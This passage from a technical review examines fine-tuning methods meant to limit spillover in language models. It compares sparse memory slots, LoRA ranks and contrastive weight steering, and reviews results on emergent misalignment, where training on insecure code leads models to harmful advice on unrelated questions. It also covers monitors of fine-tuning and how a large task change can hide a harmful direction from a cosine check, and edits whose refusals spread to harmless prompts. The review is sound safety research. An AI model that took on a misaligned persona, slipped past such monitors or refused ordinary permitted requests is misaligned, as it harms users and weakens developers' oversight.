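Here |B| is the number of background batches of general text, 1,000 in the main experiments, and b_i is the number of those batches that read slot i. A slot that takes 2% of the reads in the new batch but is read in every background batch scores 0.02 × log(1) = 0. A slot that takes 0.1% of the reads and is read in nine background batches scores 0.001 × log(1001/10), or about 0.0046, so it ranks higher. At each step, training changes only the values of the 500 top-scoring slots.

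In one experiment, a model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another and was tested on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

Lin and colleagues used the optimiser that suited each method best, which was plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW for the other two. This difference does not explain the gap, because the sparse method also forgot less when all three used AdamW. Full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent scored 0.01 on NaturalQuestions when it learned the new facts best, compared with 0.14 at learning rates too low to teach it much. The memory layer does not protect the model by itself, since fine-tuning all the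 weights of the same memory model caused severe forgetting. Picking the 500 most-read slots without correcting for background use taught the facts about as well but caused more forgetting, so the benefit comes partly from which slots change and not just from how few.

If an off-target input reads none of the changed slots, its output stays exactly the same, because the rest of the model is frozen. An ordinary mask doesn't guarantee this, since every input passes through the trainable weights. But updating 500 slots per step for 1,000 steps could change up to half the table, which means many inputs will read at least one changed slot.

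Most existing models have no memory layer, so Gupta and colleagues added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, trained them on general conversations, and then fine-tuned selected slots on medical exam questions. Among the versions that learned the task, the one that best preserved existing knowledge gained 2.5 percentage points on the exam and lost 0.4 on trivia. LoRA gained 4.6 and lost 6.3, and full fine-tuning gained 5.4 and lost 9.3. The smaller loss is encouraging, but the sparse method also learned only about half as much, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison by Lin and colleagues. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared two formulas for scoring slots, TF-IDF and one based on KL divergence, and found that the better choice depended on the training data.

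### Limiting rank

LoRA can change every layer while limiting the number of directions in which each weight matrix can change. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) tested it on code and maths. According to the summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), LoRA at low ranks usually gained less on the target subject than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's other abilities. A developer might conclude that a very low rank is the cautious choice.

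Drake and Eberstadt found a case where it was the worst. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a general model with 32 billion weights, on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues, with adapters on all linear layers. They then asked the same eight open questions and collected 800 answers per rank.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
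| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data gave about 0.3% misaligned answers. The rank-1 adapter therefore produced the most off-target harm, even though the model learned very little of the insecure coding in the data. Higher-rank models answered more often in code, which cannot count as a harmful opinion, but the trend also holds among coherent prose answers. The contrast between rank 32 and full fine-tuning appeared in four repeated training runs.

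Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so training amplifies a harmful persona that the model already contains. They estimated a direction for this persona from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The rank-32 update was 3.7 times as concentrated on that direction as a random update of the same size, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. They also tested whether the adapters' effect came simply from moving the model less, by adding a penalty to full fine-tuning that limited how far the model moved. Even the strongest penalty left misalignment at 1.1%, while the insecure coding disappeared, so a small update alone did not reproduce the effect.

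Full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time in the same model family, so the result doesn't show that full fine-tuning is safe. The peak at rank 1 also didn't appear in the versions with 7 and 14 billion weights, which gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank when trained on insecure code.

Other models show the opposite trend. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on three datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Average misalignment rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128, with one training run per combination. One of the four models, Mistral 7B, reached 18% even at rank 4. Low-rank adapters may have learned less in the same number of steps, which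 would reduce misalignment without making the training more precise.

A single rank-1 adapter can be enough to cause broad misalignment, even in a model where Drake and Eberstadt saw almost no effect from insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used the rank-1 set-up from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) to train Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, and misalignment rose sharply on unrelated questions. Training on 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove the misalignment and stop further risky advice from bringing it back. This apparent resistance came largely from the safe answers being longer. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

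### Why few trainable weights can have wide effects

A rank-1 adapter consists of two lists of numbers, a and b. For an input x, it changes the layer's output by

b(a · x)

A rank-1 adapter changes a layer's output only along b, but it does so for every input x where a · x isn't zero. Rank therefore limits the variety of changes a layer can make, not the number of inputs they affect. If later layers respond to b by shifting the model towards a harmful persona, a single adapter can cause that shift on questions about marriage as well as code. Rank doesn't limit the size of the change either. LoRA usually multiplies BA by α/r, where r is the rank and the developer chooses α. Rao and colleagues used α = 256 with rank 1, a multiplier of 256, and α = 64 with rank 32, a multiplier of 2.

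The broad effect of a restricted update can also be useful, when a developer wants a broad change. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward layers were enough to make a 14-billion-weight reasoning model behave safely without losing its reasoning ability. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained small shifts to the signals between layers, using 0.04% as many parameters as the model has weights, and came within 0.9% of the average accuracy of full fine-tuning.

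There is good evidence that masks and memory slots reduce one kind of spillover, the loss of facts and skills that standard tests measure. Pang, Aguilar and Lin and their colleagues all showed less of this loss without much worse performance on the new task. Accuracy tests on trivia or commonsense would not detect emergent misalignment, though, because a model can answer trivia as well as it did before and still advise an unhappy spouse to hire a hitman. Sparse memory fine-tuning comes closest to limiting which inputs an update can affect, but Lin and colleagues tested it on factual learning, where the new information belongs to particular names and places. A persona can affect answers on any subject, so it may depend on the widely used slots that their method avoids changing, or it may still be learned through the slots that remain trainable.

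## Steering with the difference between two fine-tuned models

Contrastive weight steering edits a model after training, using the difference between the weights of two fine-tuned copies. Unlike masks and low-rank adapters, it doesn't restrict the training itself. Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, designed it for developers who have good examples of a behaviour in only a few situations and want the change to carry over to many others.

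### How the method works

Suppose a developer wants a model to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The developer gives the model a system prompt that asks for sycophancy and collects its answers to some simple questions, then repeats this with a prompt that asks for the opposite. Fine-tuning one copy on the first set of answers gives the weights θ⁺, and fine-tuning another on the second set gives θ⁻. The training examples leave out the system prompts, so each copy has to learn the behaviour without being told to show it. The steering direction is

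w = θ⁺ − θ⁻

Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights, θ + αw, should make the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it, θ − αw, should make the model less so. The model can be the original or another one fine-tuned from it.

The method builds on task vectors, which date from 2022. A task vector, τ, is the change in a model's weights from a single fine-tuning run. Researchers add several task vectors to one model to combine skills, or subtract one to remove a behaviour. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), addition works well only if the vectors for different tasks occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces and so don't interfere.

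Contrastive steering uses the difference between two task vectors, w = τ⁺ − τ⁻, which cancels whatever they have in common. For example, suppose a model has two weights, where the first controls the format of its answers and the second controls sycophancy. Both datasets teach the same format, so τ⁺ might be (3, 1) and τ⁻ might be (3, −1), which makes w equal to (0, 2). Subtracting half of w lowers the second weight by 1 and leaves the first unchanged. Subtracting τ⁺ would also lower the first weight by 3, which would disturb the format.

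Subtraction cancels only the changes that both models share. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, w will contain a change in length as well. Random differences between the two training runs also stay in w.

### Four experiments

Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with persona vectors, a form of activation steering that uses the same kind of contrasting answers. On sycophancy questions unlike those in the training data, activation steering was weak. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. This matters because a model can stop complimenting a user and still endorse the user's mistake.

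Another experiment used fine-tuning that encouraged sycophancy as a side effect. The model learned to find greatest common divisors from prompts in which the user suggested an answer. The suggested answer was always right in training, so the model could fit the examples equally well by calculating the answer or by copying the user. In the test, the suggested answer was always wrong. Steering against sycophancy partly corrected the fine-tuned model, and weight steering again worked better than activation steering.

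In the "evil" experiment, models were steered towards harmful behaviour and then given multiple-choice questions with an ethical and an unethical option. When the models answered directly, activation steering carried over to these questions less well than weight steering. When they reasoned in writing first, the results depended heavily on the exact format, but activation steering generally made the reasoning and the final choice disagree more often.

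In the last experiment, fine-tuning on the GSM8K maths problems made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fierro and Roger tried to restore its refusals using only a narrow set of flagrantly harmful questions. They tested the model on GSMDanger, a set of harmful questions phrased like GSM8K problems. Weight steering brought back some refusals and kept the gains in maths, while activation steering with the same refusal data did not work. Mixing refusal examples into the maths training also generalised surprisingly far, so a developer who still controls the training run may not need weight steering for this problem.

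The researchers checked for side effects with multiple-choice tests. They acknowledge that this check was narrow and that the method needs testing on a broader range of capabilities.

### A wider check for side effects

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) ran a somewhat broader check in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, which compares contrastive weight steering with their own method. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on evil, hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy, and used a language model to score each trait from 0 to 100. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, which requires the model to work out an answer.

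Each cell in the table gives the score before and after subtracting a direction from a model whose system prompt encouraged the trait.

| Model and trait subtracted | Trait score | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 → 1.6 | 68.3 → 68.4 | 77.1 → 77.2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 → 3.3 | 68.3 → 64.2 | 77.1 → 0.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 → 24.9 | 68.3 → 68.0 | 77.1 → 77.6 |
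| Qwen, evil | 69.9 → 0.0 | 71.8 → 70.9 | 78.5 → 15.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 → 0.0 | 71.8 → 71.4 | 78.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 → 5.8 | 71.8 → 71.4 | 78.5 → 80.4 |

Weight steering had a stronger effect than activation steering in all six cases, both when the researchers subtracted the direction to suppress the trait and when they added it. But in two cases the model lost most or all of its ability to solve maths problems. When they subtracted the evil direction from Qwen, its GSM8K score fell by 63 points but its MMLU score fell by less than one, so researchers using only a multiple-choice test would have missed almost all of the damage.

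The test was somewhat harsh on the method because Perin and colleagues tuned α only for adding w. They chose the value that produced the strongest trait while keeping the answers coherent, then reversed its sign to subtract w. These values were 4 to 6 on Llama and 10 to 18 on Qwen. A smaller α might have suppressed evil in Qwen without ruining its maths.

Subtracting plain task vectors suppressed every trait less but never took GSM8K below 75%. So cancelling the shared part of two updates did not prevent side effects here. This comparison can't establish whether the contrast itself caused them, because the task vectors were trained at five times the learning rate and only the contrastive difference was multiplied by such large numbers.

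Fierro and Roger suggest that steering works because weight differences are small enough for the model to respond to them almost linearly. Earlier evidence supports this only in part. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced image models with their linear approximations and found that adding task vectors then gave much lower accuracy, although subtracting them worked better. In Perin and colleagues' experiments, the effects of large edits were not additive. Subtracting the sycophancy vector from Qwen cut its sycophancy score to 5.8, but subtracting the evil vector as well left the score at 30.1. GSM8K accuracy was 15.7% after subtracting the evil vector alone and 54.2% after subtracting the evil and hallucination vectors together.

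### When a weight change equals an activation shift

If a layer computes Wz from an input z, changing W by ΔW adds ΔWz to its output, whereas activation steering usually adds a fixed vector s. The two have the same effect on a given input if s = ΔWz, but they match on every input only if ΔWz is constant. Changing a layer's bias is equivalent to adding a fixed vector, because the bias is the same for every input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a rank-1 update to W acts as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

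*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) converts a weight update into a fixed vector by averaging the update's first-order effects over a set of prompts. Averaging can lose the update's selectivity between prompts. Suppose an update shifts the activations by 2b on a request for feedback and by zero on an arithmetic problem. The averaged vector shifts them by b on both prompts, which is too little for the request and an unwanted change for the arithmetic problem.

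One of their error bounds reflects this problem and grows with how much the effect varies between prompts. The other reflects the limits of a linear approximation and grows at least as fast as the square of the steering strength.

Adila and colleagues work out the comparison for the feed-forward block found in most current language models. The block uses two matrices to turn its input h into an intermediate list m, and a third, W_d, to turn m into its output. Small changes to the first two matrices affect the output in the same way, to first order, as a small shift in h. A change to W_d adds the term

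(ΔW_d)m

which has no counterpart when the developer shifts h. A shift applied after the block can supply it. Adila and colleagues recommend waiting until the model has also added the block's output to the residual stream, because the shift can then account for changes in the attention weights too.

A shift that can differ for every input can always reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly, because the developer can add the difference between the two models' activations. This equivalence is only useful if a simple rule can produce the shift. Adila and colleagues got their best results when the shift was a function of the current activations. When they trained fixed vectors instead, average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model.

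Even input-dependent shifts cannot reproduce every weight change, nor can weight changes reproduce every such shift. A simplified layer outputs x + F(x), where x is the input that the layer passes on unchanged and F(x) is what it computes. Changing the output weights can rescale F(x) but not x, while a linear shift after the layer can rescale only the sum. Getting 2x + F(x) therefore requires both a weight change that halves F(x) and a shift that doubles the resulting sum.

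Adila and colleagues note that their equivalence holds for small changes and may fail for large ones, so it is a poor guide to an edit that multiplies a weight difference by 18. They measured accuracy on the trained tasks but not side effects, so two edits that look equivalent in their tests could still differ in spillover.

The rival method from Perin and colleagues needs no fine-tuning. It turns an activation-steering vector into a rank-1 weight update that pushes the average input along that vector. At the same layer and over the same range of coefficients, this update changed the trait with less loss on MMLU than adding the vector directly, which is some evidence that the form of the edit matters.

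### Monitoring fine-tuning by direction

A developer can also use w to inspect an update without changing the model. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between the update τ and the steering direction:

cos(τ, w) = (τ · w) / (‖τ‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fierro and Roger computed it for models fine-tuned on datasets that cause emergent misalignment and for models trained on control data. They built some of their "evil" directions from emergent-misalignment datasets and others from answers to personality questions. The second kind is the harder test because those answers were unrelated to the data under inspection.

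With a few exceptions, the similarity was higher for the datasets that cause misalignment. The method therefore detected a risky update without needing a prompt that made the model misbehave, which could help with behaviour that appears only in rare situations. LoRA updates worked better for this than full fine-tuning. Fierro and Roger call the evidence preliminary and doubt that a developer could decide what to do from a single, possibly unreliable number.

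The cosine can miss a harmful change when the update also includes a large change related to the task. With a harmful direction w = (0, 2), an update of (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.32. If the task component is ten times as large, the update becomes (30, 1) and the cosine drops to 0.03, even though the model has moved just as far in the harmful direction.

The choice of direction matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the gradient of a misalignment score at the original weights. Three updates that had produced broadly misaligned models had cosines of about 0.003 to 0.004 with this gradient. These values are well above chance, since a random direction among 10 billion weights would typically give about 0.00001. But a first training step on harmless chat scored higher than any of the three, so the measure can't be used to detect misalignment. The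 gradient is the direction in which the score initially rises fastest, and a long training run can reach misalignment by a different path. A direction taken from finished training runs, like w, may avoid this problem.

Drake and Eberstadt's results also suggest that such a signal depends on the training method. LoRA updates from secure code were only 1.7 times as concentrated on the persona direction as a random update, less than half the figure for insecure code. With full fine-tuning, Drake and Eberstadt found no real difference between the two kinds of code, but there was hardly any misalignment to detect.

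Monitoring activations has stronger published results so far. Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven trait directions across 468 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Their monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. Harmless fine-tuning could also move the activations a long way, but it differed from dangerous training in the pattern across all seven directions, which a single cosine can't show.

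Any direction built from examples that people recognise as evil may miss subtler misalignment. Fierro and Roger add that it would also miss misalignment that a model reaches by reasoning at inference time, if training had not reinforced a harmful persona.

### Broad generalisation as the goal

In these steering experiments, a direction succeeds if it changes behaviour on inputs very different from the examples that produced it. The insecure-code models in Betley and colleagues' study generalised just as broadly, which was the problem in that case. A developer who wants to contain a change needs behaviour on such inputs to stay the same, but the formula θ − αw has no term that limits the edit to particular inputs.

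The training-free vectors from Perin and colleagues can change traits other than the ones they target. Subtracting their hallucination vector from Qwen cut its evil score from 69.9 to 0.02, slightly lower than with the evil vector, and cut its sycophancy score from 64.7 to 6.6. Many developers would welcome both changes, but the evil score came from tests in which the system prompt asked for evil behaviour. A developer of interactive fiction who only wanted fewer invented facts might therefore find that the model could no longer play a villain.

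Lowering α reduces the spillover but also weakens the intended change, just as a penalty on update size does. Choosing the contrasting datasets carefully gives more control, because any change they both produce equally cancels out in w, but the developer has to know in advance which behaviours to match. Otherwise the developer has to change the direction itself, for instance by keeping only the part of w in the circuit behind the behaviour, or by training both copies with a KL penalty on other inputs.

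## Limiting a weight difference to the circuit behind a behaviour

A contrastive weight difference normally covers every weight that the two fine-tuned copies were free to change. In *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) wanted a model that refuses one category of request, such as help with a crime, and still answers everything else. They used circuit discovery, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to a behaviour, to find a small part of the network that seems to control refusal. They then trained both copies under the same mask, which let only that part change, so the difference is zero everywhere else.

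### Scoring channels by their effect on refusal

The feed-forward block (MLP) in each layer adds a list of numbers to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 entries, called output channels, and each channel gets its own score.

The scoring uses pairs of prompts with similar wording. One harmless prompt asks for three adjectives that describe a day, and its partner in the Crime category asks for three words for plotting a heist. A direct test would run the model on the heist prompt, overwrite one channel with its value from the harmless prompt, and see how much the tendency to refuse changed. But that takes a separate run for every channel. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

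score of channel u = (a_u − a′_u) × ∂J/∂a_u

Here a_u is the channel's value on the harmful prompt, a′_u is its value on the harmless one, and J is a measure of refusal.

The estimate can be badly wrong if J does not respond linearly. Suppose a channel rises from 0 to 2 between the two prompts, and J rises one for one with it until the channel reaches 1, then levels off. The channel has raised J by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the score is zero. Integrated gradients, the second part of the method, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With points at 2/3, 4/3 and 2, the gradients are 1, 0 and 0, and the score becomes 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67. Kasliwal and colleagues also used three steps.

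Their J looks only at the first token of the answer. They built one set of reference probabilities from more than 100 stock refusals, such as "I must politely decline", and another from more than 100 stock acceptances. Then

J = KL(p_refuse ‖ p) − KL(p_comply ‖ p)

where p is the model's own prediction. J falls as the model gets closer to refusing. Kasliwal and colleagues describe it as rising, but the slip doesn't affect the mask, because they take the absolute value of each score before averaging over the pairs. This also means that the mask includes channels that work against refusal.

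### Building the mask and the weight difference

The mask consists of the 15% or 20% of channels with the highest scores, depending on the model and category. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 20% mask has 25,395 channels. Each channel has 14,336 incoming weights, so the mask covers about 364 million weights, or 4.5% of the model. (The appendix assigns each channel a column of the weight matrix, but with the dimensions given there it should be a row. If the code really used columns, it trained different weights from the ones it scored.)

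Most of the selected channels are in the early layers and the last one. Kasliwal and colleagues suggest that this leaves the reasoning in the middle layers alone, although those layers still receive altered inputs.

Both copies then train on the same 700 harmful prompts. One learns to answer with stock refusals, which gives θ⁺, and the other with stock acceptances, which gives θ⁻. A fixed mask zeroes the gradient of every unselected weight. The optimiser is Adam, which has no weight decay in its plain form, so the unselected weights should not change. Kasliwal and colleagues then add α(θ⁺ − θ⁻) to the original weights, as in ordinary contrastive steering.

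This training includes no harmless prompts, so the examples do not teach the model when it should still answer. The model's selectivity has to come from the mask, distinctions that the original model already makes, and the choice of α.

Kasliwal and colleagues set α separately for each model and category, and consider an edited model usable only if it refuses at most 10% of harmless prompts. The cap is needed because refusals can spread suddenly to harmless prompts. When they edited all the linear layers of Gemma 3 4B for the Health category, raising α from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the refusal rate from 47.2% to 89.0% on harmful prompts and from 4.2% to 40.2% on harmless ones. Several of the masked edits also exceeded the cap. Gemma 2 9B with the Legal edit refused 15.8% of harmless prompts, although the paper's conclusion gives 12.8% as the upper limit across all the experiments.

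Anyone repeating the work would also have to guess some of the settings. For the Crime edit of Llama 3.1 8B, α is 3.0 in the list of settings but 0.7 beside the result.

### Results with and without the mask

The experiments covered six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and five categories of prompt: Crime, Hate, Health, Legal and Sexual. "Harmful" here means only that a prompt belongs to the category the model should refuse. For example, one harmful Legal prompt asks for three terms defining a court verdict. Each test used 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. An answer counted as a refusal if either a small classifier or a language-model judge labelled it as one.

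The most informative comparison is with an unmasked edit to the same MLP output matrices. Kasliwal and colleagues tuned the strength of this edit on separate prompts to bring its refusal rate on harmful prompts close to that of the masked edit, so that the two could be compared on how often they refuse harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts refused. The last column is for a control that edits the lowest-scoring channels.

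| Model and category | Original | No mask | Highest-scoring channels | Lowest-scoring channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 83.6 / 2.6 | 65.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Hate | 61.8 / 1.4 | 79.6 / 0.8 | 83.6 / 1.0 | 74.6 / 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Health | 12.2 / 1.2 | 49.2 / 13.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Legal | 4.4 / 1.2 | 46.8 / 7.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 | 18.8 / 1.6 |
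| Llama 3.1 8B, Sexual | 8.4 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 | 46.2 / 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 83.0 / 3.0 | 90.8 / 2.8 | 79.8 / 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Hate | 64.6 / 0.4 | 85.0 / 1.0 | 91.0 / 1.2 | 87.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Health | 4.6 / 0.4 | 52.4 / 12.4 | 52.2 / 9.6 | 62.6 / 26.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Legal | 1.0 / 0.4 | 34.0 / 6.4 | 36.8 / 11.2 | 27.2 / 8.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Sexual | 8.0 / 0.4 | 75.0 / 3.4 | 74.2 / 3.2 | 70.6 / 3.2 |

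In the first row, the paper's main example, the model refused 77 of the 500 harmless prompts after the unmasked edit and 13 after the masked edit. The mask also worked well on Gemma 3 12B in the Sexual category, where refusals of harmful prompts rose from 65.8% to 84.0% and refusals of harmless prompts fell from 2.4% to 1.2%.

In the Sexual category on Llama 3.1 8B, the masked edit did worse than the unmasked one. Refusals of harmful prompts were almost equal, but refusals of harmless prompts nearly doubled, from 19 to 36. On Llama 3.2 3B, the masked edit was worse on both measures in two categories. For Hate, it refused 71.8% of harmful prompts, against 74.0% without the mask, and 3.6% of harmless ones, against 0.8%. For Health, it refused 24.2% of harmful prompts, against 32.8%, and 8.4% of harmless ones, against 3.2%.

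The Legal results show no consistent benefit. In all six models, the edit that led to more refusals of harmful prompts also led to more refusals of harmless ones. A difference in edit strength alone could produce that pattern. Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge exceptions in a few Health and Legal cases, but still conclude that their method beats unmasked weight steering at matched rates of harmful refusal. Their figures support that conclusion only for some models and categories.

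### Other differences between the two edits

Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the gap to the mask because both edits change the same family of weights. But they trained the selected weights directly for 8 epochs (passes through the data) in the masked copies, and trained LoRA adapters of rank 32 for 25 epochs in the unmasked ones. Drake and Eberstadt's results on insecure code showed that rank alone can change how far a behaviour spreads, so some of the 12.8-point gap in the Crime example may come from the difference in training. A fair test would train both versions the same way and change only the mask.

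The masked method's results also vary a good deal between experiments. In the main comparison, the Crime edit of Llama 3.2 3B refused 67.0% of harmful prompts and 10.8% of harmless ones. In a later experiment on combining categories, the single-category Crime edit of the same model refused 81.2% and 1.4%, which is better on both measures. That difference is larger than most of the gains from the mask. Each experiment used a single random seed, so there is no estimate of the variation between runs.

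The case against editing the whole network is weaker than it looks. Kasliwal and colleagues call this version uniformly worse at matched harmful refusal, but for Gemma 3 4B they compare it at α = 1.5, where the model with the Sexual edit refused 32.2% of harmless prompts. At α = 1.0, the model refused 83.0% of harmful prompts and 3.6% of harmless ones, compared with 74.2% and 3.2% for the circuit edit. In this case, editing every linear layer raised harmful refusal by almost nine points and added two refusals per 500 harmless prompts.

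### Do the high-scoring channels matter?

The control with the lowest-scoring channels is cleaner because it used the same training, α and number of channels. On Llama 3.1 8B, editing the highest-scoring channels produced about 20 points more harmful refusal on average than editing the lowest-scoring ones. The higher-scoring channels therefore have more influence on refusal.

These results are weaker evidence about selectivity. The low-scoring edit had a weaker effect on Llama, but it also caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts in most categories. In the Sexual category, it raised refusals of harmful prompts from 8.4% to 46.2% and refusals of harmless prompts only from 1.2% to 1.8%. Kasliwal and colleagues did not test whether a larger α would make the low-scoring edit as effective as the high-scoring one, or whether it would then cause fewer or more refusals of harmless prompts than the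 high-scoring edit.

On Gemma 3 4B the choice of channels mattered much less. The refusal rate on harmful prompts averaged less than 4 points higher with the high-scoring channels than with the low-scoring ones, and in the Hate category even the low-scoring channels did slightly better than the unmasked edit on both measures. The Crime result is the best evidence for the mask on this model. Both sets of channels gave a 2.8% refusal rate on harmless prompts, but the rate on harmful prompts was 11 points higher with the high-scoring set.

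The lowest-scoring channels are also a weak comparison, since they may have little effect on anything. A random set of the same size would be a more natural comparison, but Kasliwal and colleagues did not include one. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ran such a control for a different kind of edit in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. (Seth and Sankarapu worked on both papers.) They scored rows of weights by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, then set the highest-scoring rows to zero without any training. The models refused far more hate and crime prompts and still answered most harmless ones. Zeroing random rows, with the same number from each layer, did not have this effect. So the result depended on which rows the researchers zeroed, not only on which layers the rows came from.

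Eswar and colleagues also found that two scoring methods, one of them based on integrated gradients, chose largely different rows, yet both sets produced refusals. Which method worked better depended on whether the model was a Llama or a Qwen. More than one set of rows can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour, so a developer who freezes one set to contain a change might not stop training from producing the same behaviour through another.

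A stable ranking also doesn't guarantee a good mask. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama 3.1 8B by average activation and got almost the same order from 8 text samples as from 128, with a correlation of 0.994. But when they removed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose to about 140,000. Removing the 30% ranked lowest by integrated gradients gave a perplexity of 98, even though that ranking was slightly less stable.

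### Unfamiliar prompts and general abilities

The edits carried over to prompts unlike the training data. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests phrased to get around safety training, the refusal rate rose from 32.0% to between 53.4% and 92.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0% to between 33.0% and 88.6% for Gemma 3 4B, depending on the category of the edit. On HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, it rose from about 84% to at least 96.5% in both models. These tests count only refusals of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

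One result depended on how the researchers counted refusals. When they searched the answers for stock phrases, the Crime edit of Gemma 3 12B appeared to cut refusals from 97.1% to 40.2% on AdvBench, a further set of harmful requests. A safety classifier measured a 100% refusal rate for the edited model, so the edit had probably changed the wording of the refusals.

The edits mostly preserved general abilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of the original on MMLU and on the GSM8K maths problems. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about format and length, the Sexual edit lowered the score from 73.9% to 65.4%, and the Health and Legal edits each lowered it by 5 points. Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score rose from 33.4% to as much as 41.0%. Training on stock refusals is unlikely to have taught the model any facts, so the edit may have changed how it formats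 its answers.

Kasliwal and colleagues report these scores only for the original models and the masked edits. Without scores for the unmasked edits, we can't tell whether the mask protected these abilities or they were never at much risk.

### Overlap between categories

The masks for different categories have much in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average overlap between two masks is 0.571, measured as shared channels divided by all the channels in either mask, so two masks share about 73% of their channels. Two random 20% masks would have an overlap of about 0.11.

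As a result, an edit for one category also affects the others. On SORRY-Bench, a broad set of unsafe requests, the Crime edit of Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals on legal advice and tax evasion from 65% to 100%. The Crime edit of Gemma 3 4B raised them from 30% to 95%, compared with 75% for the Legal edit. Kasliwal and colleagues present this transfer as a strength, but a developer who wanted the model to refuse help with crimes and still discuss legal questions would count it as spillover. The main test would not detect this spillover, because its harmless prompts come from outside all five categories.

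Kasliwal and colleagues also combined two edits by averaging them, (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2, which halves the change to any channel that only one of them edits.

Gemma 3 4B refused 88.2% of Sexual prompts with the Sexual edit alone and 53.0% of Health prompts with the Health edit alone. With either edit, it refused about 6% of harmless prompts. Averaging the two edits lowered these rates to 82.2%, 39.6% and 1.6%. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that combining edits makes them more selective. But averaging also halves the strength of each edit, which alone could have reduced the harmless refusals. Testing each edit separately at half strength would show whether this explains the drop.

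Combining the Crime, Hate and Sexual categories on Llama 3.2 3B kept refusals of harmless requests at 1.2% and lowered refusals of harmful requests by 1 to 8 percentage points in each category. The Sexual and Health pair did worse on that model, where refusals of harmful requests in the Sexual category fell from 51.8% to 32.6%.

### Refusal as a test case

Refusal suits this method because it usually shows in the first few words of an answer, so a score based on the first token can detect it. Sycophancy may only become apparent several sentences in, and Kasliwal and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for it. The models could also already refuse before they were edited, and the researchers attribute the weaker Health and Legal results to how poorly the original models separated those subjects from harmless requests.

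Another limitation is that the scoring ranks channels only by their influence on refusal. A channel that strongly affects refusal may affect many other behaviours too, so changing it could cause spillover. A better selection rule might combine the refusal score with a measure of general importance, such as Aguilar's disturbance score.

The largest model in these experiments has 12 billion weights. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, fine-tuning on insecure code caused substantial misalignment only at 32 billion weights, so success at the smaller scale is limited evidence that a circuit mask would contain a broader change in a larger model.

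## Projecting updates away from protected directions

A mask protects individual weights, whereas projection protects combinations of them, such as a sum. The developer writes the protected directions as the columns of a matrix U, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and replaces the gradient g with Pg, where

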